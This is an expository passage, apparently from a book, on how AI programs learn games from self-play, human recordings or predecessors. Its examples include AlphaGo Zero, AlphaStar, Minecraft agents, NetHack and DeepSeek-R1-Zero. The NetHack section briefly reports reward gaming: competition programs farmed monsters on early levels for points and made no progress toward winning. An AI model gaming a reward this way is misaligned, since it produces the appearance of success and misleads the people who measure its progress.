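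## Programs that learned games without human examples

Salimans and Chen's program needed a person to play Montezuma's Revenge before it could start learning. A program that learns from scratch gets no human examples or text. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. It plays Go, a board game more than two thousand years old in which two players try to surround territory by placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program had accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days.

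DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. In March 2016 a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random moves.

### Learning from games against itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that learns through self-play, meaning that it plays both sides of each game. The program uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable settings that start at random values. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number *v*, between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), that predicts the result for the player to move.

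1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each point it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average forecast from earlier continuations through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates highly, and turns to others if those disappoint.
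2. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move with a probability that matches how often the search tried it. After that it always plays the most-tried move. Some added random noise makes the search look now and then at moves the network would ignore.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
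4. Training then adjusts the network's settings *θ* to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities **p** that differ from **π**, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. The last discourages extreme settings.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over the job of producing games.

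The method works because a search that looks ahead usually picks better moves than the network would pick alone. The network learns to choose those better moves without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The rules give a result only when a game ends, but the network learns from those results to predict the winner from mid-game positions. The search can then judge moves without playing to the end.

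This kind of training is closer to one learner with a very long life than to a village, although no human individual learns like this either. Each network starts with all the settings of the one before it, so it avoids the copying errors and the time spent catching up that slowed the chains in the totem-pole game. Many games also run at once, and one network learns from all of them. Testing each new network against the best so far does somewhat resemble a cultural ratchet, and the successive networks could be described as a chain of learners.

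### Results against programs that had human help

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It predicted about 60 per cent of them correctly and at first played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours but was still worse at predicting human moves. Human games gave the imitator a head start, but it could not improve on them because it never practised.

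AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero. It started from human games and then improved by self-play with the same algorithm, and in January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. The match shows that a program can play at this level without learning from human games. It doesn't show that human games held Master back, because Master also used features that people had designed by hand.

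DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero dropped the test in step 5 and kept updating a single network. After four hours of training it overtook the chess program Stockfish, whose method of judging positions programmers and grandmasters had developed over decades. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 at Go. Chess players objected that Stockfish had run with little memory and a fixed minute for each move. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155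 and lost six.

### Lifetimes of play

A person who played ten quick games a day for fifty years would finish 182,500 games, and one who played a single serious game a day would finish 18,250. The table shows how many lifetimes each training run equals at those two rates.

| Training run | Games | Time | Lifetimes at ten games a day | Lifetimes at one game a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 27 | 270 |
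| AlphaGo Zero, longer run | 29 million | 40 days | 160 | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 240 | 2,400 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 130 | 1,300 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 115 | 1,150 |

AlphaZero's training runs were short because 5,000 specialised processors generated games in parallel. The program also got more practice than the number of games suggests, since it examined hundreds of continuations before every move.

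No person could play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played, but a hundred thousand people playing one game a week each would do so in about two years. Go players as a whole have surely played far more games than the program did, so it learned more per game than they had collectively. An individual professional learns faster still, becoming very strong after perhaps some thousands or tens of thousands of games, but with the help of teachers and books. Nobody knows how strong a talented person would become alone with a board and the rules.

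These results are strong evidence against the idea that a learner without a culture must level off below what a culture has reached. They fit the explanation that people have too few trials. But the programs also differed in capacity, so the results don't show that capacity is unimportant. The longer AlphaGo Zero run used a network with twice as many layers, so nobody can tell how much of its gain came from the extra games.

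*Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, while AlphaZero's 44 million training games probably contained fewer than ten billion. So few trials would have found nothing on a combination lock, but chess positions resemble one another, so what the network learns from one improves its judgement of many others. An exposed king, for example, is dangerous in most positions.

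The learner also needs an opponent it can sometimes beat. A program playing at random would lose every game against Stockfish, so the results could not be used to tell its better moves from its worse ones. Two random players each win some of the time, so their results are useful from the start. In self-play, the opponent improves exactly as much as the program does.

### What the programs found, kept and dropped

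Go players have studied openings in the corners of the board for centuries and call the standard sequences joseki. AlphaGo Zero found at least five that professionals use. After ten hours of training it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it most often played a sequence in which one player invades the corner at the point three lines from each edge. That sequence is common in professional games, but the program later replaced it with a variation that people had not known. In general play, it captured stones greedily after three hours, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it took account of territory and influence.

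Human players learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it runs diagonally across the board. Teachers can explain it to beginners in a minute. To find out by trial that a ladder works, a player has to foresee a long sequence of moves, so an idea that is easy to teach can still be hard to discover.

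Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve chess openings most common in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all twelve and played each frequently at some point in its training. Of the ten match games they published, AlphaZero won two as Black, and both began with the Berlin Defence, an old and respected reply to one of the most common human openings.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues tested whether simple formulas could calculate the values of human chess concepts, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, from the network's internal activity. By the end of training, the formulas worked for many concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at around the time when many of these formulas began to work. A successful formula shows only that the network contains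 the information, and the network may not use it to choose moves. But the result suggests that much of what chess players teach one another reflects the game itself, and that a different learner will tend to discover it too.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for things AlphaZero had learned that people had not. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. The researchers extracted some of the program's concepts and used earlier stages of its training to pick out complex positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of these positions and then did better on others. Four players is a small sample, and people often improve on a second round of puzzles. But if the grandmasters learned something, a discovery that no human had made passed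 into human culture by ordinary social learning.

### Montezuma's Revenge without a demonstration

Single-player games have no opponent matched to the learner's skill, so a beginner may never see a reward. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a player of Montezuma's Revenge gets the first reward only after climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole and then a platform, climbing down again, avoiding an enemy, climbing another ladder and taking a key. DQN, a program that had learned to play many other Atari games well, still scored zero after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

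*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that solved this problem by keeping an archive of the situations it had reached, each with a saved copy of the game. The program picks a situation, reloads its saved game, makes random moves from there and adds any new situations to the archive. Because it always returns to a saved situation before exploring, it never has to find the ladder and the pole again by luck. To decide whether two screens count as the same situation, it shrinks each to a coarse grey image and compares them.

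This produces a run that works only if the game behaves identically every time. Go-Explore therefore has another phase, in which it trains under conditions that vary unpredictably. As in Salimans and Chen's method, training starts near the end of a successful run and the start moves backwards, but Go-Explore supplies the successful run itself.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points with no knowledge of the game. Its average rose fifteenfold, to 666,474, when the researchers gave it a little human advice about how to tell situations apart, using facts such as which room the character was in. Its best run with this advice passed 18 million. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the human record as 1.2 million.

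The 2020 paper also describes a version that learned to walk back to a chosen place instead of reloading it. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the program learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. Stranded explorers such as Alexander Selkirk, who lay unconscious after falling from a cliff, could not take such risks without penalty.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

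Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials in a randomly generated world and make tools from them. Diamonds lie deep underground, and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine them, so a player must first make a series of simpler tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds from scratch. The program used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, so nobody had tuned it specially for Minecraft.

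Without being given the rules of the game, DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will follow from each action, then practises on sequences that the model generates. In Minecraft it trained for up to 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. An experienced player can find a diamond in roughly half an hour.

In each episode, the program also earned one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe, these rewards signaled partial progress. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a program that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding a button down for long. The program had no human examples, but the list of twelve items came from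 people who knew how to get a diamond.

*TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 only occasionally finds a diamond in Minecraft. DreamerV3's makers suggested teaching later programs from internet videos. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes the program's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded human play.

### NetHack, still unsolved

NetHack, a dungeon game released in 1987, is the clearest case where learning from scratch has failed. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the depths of a randomly generated dungeon and escape with it, and death ends the game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that people often take years to win for the first time, even with the help of the NetHack Wiki, where players share what they have learned. Most human winners therefore rely heavily on cultural know-how.

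A program rewarded only for winning almost never receives a reward, so it learns nothing. Researchers have rewarded the game's own score instead, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that many high-scoring programs in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, which earned points without bringing them closer to the amulet.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, rewarded their program for revealing new parts of the map. They added four other rewards, for going back up a level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience, and let the program change the mixture of rewards as it played. It trained for 40 billion steps, which would take a person pressing one key a second without sleeping almost 1,270 years.

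The program did better than its rivals but remained in the early part of the game. It reliably visited two landmarks in different branches of the dungeon, and found the entrance to a third branch about twice as often as the next best program. Standard reinforcement learning entered the first side branch in fewer than half its games, probably because it always went downwards and never returned to look for a missed entrance. Like this program, many others are designed so that one part directs another, in the hope that they will plan further ahead. Tests by Matthews and colleagues suggest that their program did better mainly because it explored better.

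The program's score also depends on what its character starts with. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports much higher scores for Monks than for Rangers or Archaeologists, even after 30 billion training samples. A Monk can fight well with bare hands, so the program can get through the early game without learning to use weapons and armour.

The test may explain some of the failure. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that the software that researchers use hides much of the game from programs and limits what they can do. But Matthews and colleagues gave their program the full set of actions, and it still came nowhere near winning. They believe that only humans have ever beaten NetHack, but NetHackWiki's *Bot* records a win by a bot in January 2015. People had written that bot to play the game, so it relied on their know-how.

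Language models, which learn from a large body of human text before they play, have not solved NetHack either. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let several models play ten new games per round and write notes, strategies and tools for the next round. Over 40 rounds, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average score from about 2,000 to about 6,000, which is still an early-game score. Most of the other models barely improved, and some got worse. The models had a few hundred games to learn from instead of billions of steps, but they had presumably read a good deal about NetHack beforehand.

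### What the successes had in common

The programs that succeeded worked under conditions that a stranded explorer would envy.

| | Go, chess and shogi | Montezuma's Revenge (Go-Explore) | Minecraft (DreamerV3) | NetHack (no win from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or simulator | Exact rules, which the program used to look ahead | Simulator that could save and reload | Simulator, plus a model the program learned | Simulator |
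| Restarts | New games at will, and any position during search | From any saved moment | From the beginning, in a new world | From the beginning, in a new dungeon |
| Cost of failure | One lost game, which was also training data | None | End of the episode | End of the game |
| Signal | Win, draw or loss in every game | Points, often hundreds of actions apart, and new situations | One point for each of twelve items | Map revealed, and four other rewards that people chose |
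| Matched opponent | Yes, itself | No | No | No |

The NetHack programs failed even though they had a simulator, harmless failure, free restarts and an enormous number of trials. Go-Explore and DreamerV3 show that a matched opponent isn't always necessary. The successful programs had either a result that always gave information about the goal, a way of keeping partial progress, or a series of rewards that led all the way to the goal. The NetHack rewards stopped long before the amulet.

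The comparison is loose, because the programs and the games differ in many other ways. NetHack is longer and more varied than Montezuma's Revenge, and nobody has run all these programs on all these games with the same amount of training. A program might yet win NetHack without human examples if it trained for much longer or had a better way of exploring.

People gave these programs other help besides the simulators. The Go program's designers matched its network to the grid of the board and used the fact that a Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection. AlphaZero won without using rotations and reflections, so that help was not essential. The twelve Minecraft rewards probably were essential, because without them the program would have had to make an iron pickaxe and dig up a diamond by luck before it got any sign that either was worth doing.

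## Programs that learn from human records or from one another

DreamerV3 had to learn by trial and error how to get each of the twelve Minecraft items. Other programs start with records of people who already know how to do the task. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft program on about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing, then compared it with a program that learned from scratch.

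### Minecraft from videos of people playing

A video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the screen before and after it, and it got about 91 per cent of keystrokes right. They used this network to label the online videos with actions, then trained a larger network to predict the player's next action from the video so far. When the larger network plays, it does what it predicts a person would do. This is a form of pretraining, which means training a model on a large body of human text or recordings before it learns by trial and error. The search phrases used to find the videos included "minecraft survival for beginners", so some of the players were probably teaching.

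The program used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and chose an action twenty times a second. To get a log, a player must hold down the attack button for three seconds, or sixty actions in a row. A program with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would do this about once in a billion billion attempts.

After watching the videos, the network could chop down trees and turn the logs into planks. It made about 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Networks trained on less than 5,000 hours of video made no crafting tables.

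Baker and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. In games limited to ten minutes, the program earned a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It played about 1.3 million games, or some 22 years of play. A program that started with random settings earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. The program that started from the videos learned to mine iron ore and make a furnace, but not to smelt the iron. The best version, which had extra training on videos of the early game, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of its games, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal and time limit did these in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games, respectively.

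The videos helped because they made occasional successes more likely, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the actions that led to them. The program that got stuck at the furnace had been trained on videos of people smelting iron, but it probably did so itself too rarely to earn the reward more than a few times, if at all.

The researchers also penalised the program for acting very differently from the original imitator, to keep it from forgetting what it had learned from the videos. Without the penalty, it stopped improving after about 100,000 games and got only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had apparently forgotten the later steps while practising on trees, before it had a chance to use them.

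Baker and colleagues describe these tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. That claim was too strong for collecting diamonds, which DreamerV3 later learned to do without any human examples, though in a version of the game where blocks broke faster. People can evidently shorten a program's search either by showing it how to play or by making the game easier to explore.

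### AlphaStar and human games of StarCraft

DeepMind's Go program did better without human games, but the company took a different approach to StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. A program has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and takes thousands of them before it learns who has won. AlphaGo Zero could use the exact rules of Go to look ahead from any position, but the StarCraft program, AlphaStar, could not look ahead in this way.

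In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players. This version was already better than 84 per cent of ranked players. After a further 44 days of training against a league of other versions of itself, AlphaStar was better than 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

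AlphaStar kept using the human games during those 44 days. As in the Minecraft experiment, the researchers penalised it for straying far from the imitator. They also sometimes rewarded it for following the opening of a particular human game (the first twenty buildings and units the player made). If a program has learned to fight well with ground troops, its first clumsy attempts to use aircraft will lose. Reinforcement learning will then steer it away from aircraft, and it will hardly ever find the thousands of correct steps that make them worthwhile. The human games kept AlphaStar trying strategies it would otherwise have abandoned.

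The researchers tested how much this mattered in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of armies. They rated each version on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

| Version of AlphaStar | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator | 1,400 |
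| The same, with rewards for following human openings as well | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418, and the program that had no human games played closer to the level of doing nothing than to the level of that opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when it started from the imitator. Most of the later improvement came when the researchers also kept the program close to human play.

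DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* claims that a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without some prior knowledge. The experiment supports this only for the amount of training it allowed, about ten billion steps. OpenAI Five learned a similarly complicated game, Dota 2, by playing against itself and beat a team of professionals. But its makers simplified some of the rules and designed its rewards by hand, so it too benefited from what people knew about the game.

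Learning from human games does not seem to have limited AlphaStar to human ideas. The professional player Diego Schwimer said its strategies and style were entirely its own. But unlike the Go program, AlphaStar needed those games. A game with exact rules and a clear result is evidently much easier to learn alone than one in which a beginner's experiments nearly always fail.

### What people bring to a new game

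People learn a simple video game in minutes with the help of what they already know, while programs that start from scratch need millions of actions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on this prior knowledge.

The researchers built a game like a small Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They made several versions that looked different but worked the same way. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of keys, ladders and spikes. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal.

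| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
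| All the visual clues masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everybody got the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The version with every clue masked was so frustrating that many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Several players said they could finish it only by memorising it.

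Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program, on a smaller game because the original was too hard for it. The program needed about four million actions, whether or not the pictures were meaningful. People needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with altered ones. The program slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers think this is because its network was designed on the assumption that similar-looking things are similar, so even this program did not learn entirely from scratch.

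Only some of what the players knew was cultural know-how. People learn from others that keys open doors, but infants of two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes, and by three to five months they group things by similarity. Dubey and colleagues point out that players did worst without the kind of knowledge that children acquire earliest. This supports Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby's claim that inborn abilities narrow the search when people improvise. A stranded sailor has these abilities even without local know-how.

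Such expectations can also mislead. The researchers made another game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Wills's expectations about nardoo misled him in a similar way.

### A language model that practised without worked examples

A language model learns from far more human material than any of these game programs. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers that people have written. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that skipped these examples and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what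 the model explored. Sutton objects on similar grounds to starting from human data at all.

For each question, mostly in mathematics and programming, the model writes sixteen answers. A simple program checks whether each one is correct and in the required format. The training then compares each answer with the others in its group, using the formula

*A* = (*r* − average *r*) / *σ*,

where *r* is the answer's reward, *σ* is the spread of rewards in the group, and *A* determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that answer. If we count only correctness and one answer of the sixteen is right, that answer gets about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26. The model therefore learns a good deal from a single lucky success. Over the whole of its training, it wrote about 5.3 million answers.

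The model's score on the 2024 papers of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, far above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

DeepSeek-AI's claim that this reasoning developed without human teaching is only partly right. Nobody gave the model worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but its pretraining text had included a great deal of mathematics, and it could solve nearly one in six of the competition problems before reinforcement learning began. People had also written the questions and supplied the correct answers. R1-Zero is therefore a good example of how far practice can take a learner that has inherited a lot of human knowledge,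 but it is weak evidence about what a learner without culture could do.

### Whether practice adds abilities

Several researchers have since asked whether this kind of practice teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They let each model try every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

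With a single attempt, the trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, the untrained version of a fairly large model solved about 9 per cent more problems than the trained one when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share it could solve within 256 attempts. Training had made the model quicker at reaching solutions it could already find, but it had also made the model's attempts less varied, so the model no longer found some of the rarer solutions.

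A model with many attempts may guess a mathematical answer correctly by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. In an easier set of problems, the untrained model had solved 25 of these rarely solved ones, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. The comparison makes sense only for practical numbers of attempts, because a program typing at random would solve everything if it had enough of them.

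The formula above helps explain the result. If all sixteen answers are wrong, they all have the same reward, every *A* is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one in 63 groups of sixteen answers will include a correct one. The hardest problems are therefore like the combination locks, because a failed attempt doesn't show what to change.

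Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a later and more polished relative of R1-Zero, solved more problems than its untrained version, however many attempts each was given. Learning from another model, which is a form of social learning, therefore got the small model past a limit it could not pass by practice.

Other researchers think practice does add something. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an experiment with a family of puzzles called Manufactoria. A small language model did not completely solve any of them in 128 attempts, but after reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of the test puzzles. A model that only ever fails gets no signal to learn from, so the earlier stages must have supplied one. The result shows that practice can sometimes add an ability, but the puzzles were all of one kind, and a model that learned one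 good technique might solve them all.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, says it is unresolved whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. It suggests that the training mostly improves selection on problems a model can already solve, but may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model that could use tools, giving it 64 attempts at each problem. After training, the model could solve five comparison questions that it couldn't solve before, and could no longer solve one that it had solved before. If training made no difference, a result at least that favourable would still occur about one time in nine. On mathematics, which the training had not covered, the model neither gained nor lost.

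Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to combine teaching and practice. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the problems it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty of these, then had it practise on a larger set of problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times with each of five small models.

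Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the share of problems that the models could solve in 256 attempts, lowering it by 0.5 percentage points on average. The new method raised it by 9.8 points. The choice of practice problems may explain some of this gain, but a few dozen worked examples appear to have helped the models solve problems that they could not solve through practice alone. Salimans and Chen had found a similar effect with one demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. All the models in these experiments were small compared with the largest commercial ones, and Yue and colleagues say that longer training or a different kind of practice might give better results.

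### ARC-AGI-3

Dubey's players had to work out the goal of a game for themselves. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests AI models in a similar way. The puzzles come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the puzzles.

The best AI models all scored below 1 per cent at the release, but models that came out later in 2026 did far better.

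These scores don't show what a learner without culture would achieve. The models had not encountered these particular puzzles, but they had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, which presumably included descriptions of thousands of games. Human designers also made the puzzles, and their ideas about what makes a sensible game appear throughout that writing. A proper test would need a program that learned only from the puzzles. It would probably do badly if it had no more attempts than a human player, but that would not show that it could never learn them.

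### Generations of programs that watch one another

In the examples so far, programs have inherited know-how from people or from a stronger model. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked whether programs could build up know-how among themselves, and whether generations of them would do better than one program with as much experience.

In the main version of the experiment, each new program starts with random settings. During training it shares its world with a trained member of the previous generation, whose actions it can see. It is rewarded only for doing the task, not for copying, so it has to learn for itself that watching its predecessor helps. The researchers show the predecessor constantly at first, then less and less often, until by the end of training the new program has to act alone. The next generation then has that program to watch. Unlike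 AlphaGo Zero's successive networks, each new program inherits only what it can see its predecessor do.

In another version, the program's settings stay fixed and it learns only by using its memory over a few trials, much as a person learns the layout of an unfamiliar building. The researchers first had to train the programs to learn from others. They used a guide that could see the whole situation, and made the guide unreliable so that the programs would not simply trust it.

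There were three tasks:

- **Memory Sequence.** The program guesses a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each wrong digit.
- **Goal Sequence.** The program moves around a grid of seven by seven squares and has to visit three types of goal in the right order, though it can see only the nine squares in front of it.
- **Travelling Salesperson.** The program has to visit a set of cities by a short route, without being able to see where all of them are.

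The generations outperformed a single program on all three tasks. On Memory Sequence, the second generation did better than a program that had trained for as long as five generations combined. On Goal Sequence, the generations did better than a program that had trained for as long as four of them combined. On the travelling task, the second generation overtook a program that had trained for as long as five generations combined, and later generations improved little.

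In the students' totem-pole game, by contrast, lone players did better than chains when they had the same total time. Cook and colleagues attribute their result to primacy bias, in which a network relies too heavily on what it learned first and stops improving too early. A new program starts without this bias. To test the explanation, they reset the last two layers of lone programs' networks to random values during training. The resets helped, and combining them with generations helped more. The solo homing pigeons had stopped improving in much the same way.

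A program's performance also depended on how much it relied on others. If the guide in early training was too accurate, the programs learned to depend on it and did worse later, but if it was too unreliable, they never learned to use other programs' behaviour. On Goal Sequence, scores usually dipped in the last trial or two, when the programs had to manage without their predecessors.

The comparison with one lifetime is less fair than it looks. Cook and colleagues calculate total experience as lifetime length times the number of generations, which counts only one member of each generation, although three to eight were learning at the same time. In most of the experiments, the researchers also picked the best member of each generation for the next one to watch, whereas real learners have to work out for themselves whom to watch. In the memory version of the travelling task, the lone program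 meant to have equal experience failed to learn at all, so the researchers could compare the generations only with a lone program trained on shorter lifetimes.

The tasks are also very easy in one respect. Memory Sequence gives a signal for every digit, like Simon's faulty safe. A person with pencil and paper could find a sequence of 24 digits in about 130 guesses, while each program had 100,000 steps in its lifetime. The lone program therefore struggled because of how it learned, which could be fixed without culture. The experiment shows that a new generation can escape habits that trap an old one, but it doesn't show that generations can find something no single learner could.

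Language models can pass on what they learn in writing, so other models can learn from them without watching them. Cook and colleagues mention earlier work by Ben Prystawski and others in which groups of language models passed on knowledge this way from one generation to the next. In the NetHack experiment by Singh and colleagues, each model read its own notes, so it was more like a castaway with a diary than part of a chain of learners.

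## The dispute over whether enough experience can replace culture

Cook and colleagues' programs did better when they had predecessors to watch. Richard Sutton thinks such help matters much less than a learner's own experience, and he said so when Dwarkesh Patel asked him about seal hunting in the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel described Henrich's theory that nobody can reason out how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. (He mixed up the example a little, adding bait and a danger of poisoning, which sound more like fishing and manioc.) A few minutes earlier, Sutton had denied that children learn by imitation and had said that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation.

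Sutton replied that he thought about it the same way, but he called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning, prediction learning". He said that humans were animals before they had language, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's and Henrich's accounts are compatible if "small" refers to the learning mechanism. A brain that can already predict and experiment may need only a modest addition before it can copy, and copying could still supply most of what a Netsilik hunter knows. Sutton wants to explain what all intelligent animals share, while Henrich wants to explain why only humans can both live on King William Island and build ships.

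The squirrel is also a doubtful model of learning from experience alone. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich*, from earlier in 2025, Henrich mentioned the camels that explorers took to central Australia, some of which escaped and have descendants still living there. They can smell water a mile away, and their guts detoxify plants that would poison a person. A camel has no teachers, but much of the trial and error behind these abilities took place through natural selection over millions of years.

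### Sutton's case for experience

Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A learner with a goal can check what it knows by acting and seeing whether it gets the reward. A language model in pretraining learns what a person would say next, and Sutton argues that nothing in this training defines the right thing to say. He therefore rejects the idea that imitating people gives a model a foundation of knowledge.

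Sutton argued in his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that simpler methods that could use more computation then overtook them. He expects the same to happen to language models when they run out of human text and other systems can keep collecting data from their own experience. Patel asked why a program couldn't start as a language model and then practise. Sutton conceded that this wasn't a mistake in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that this was because researchers become too attached to the human-knowledge approach.

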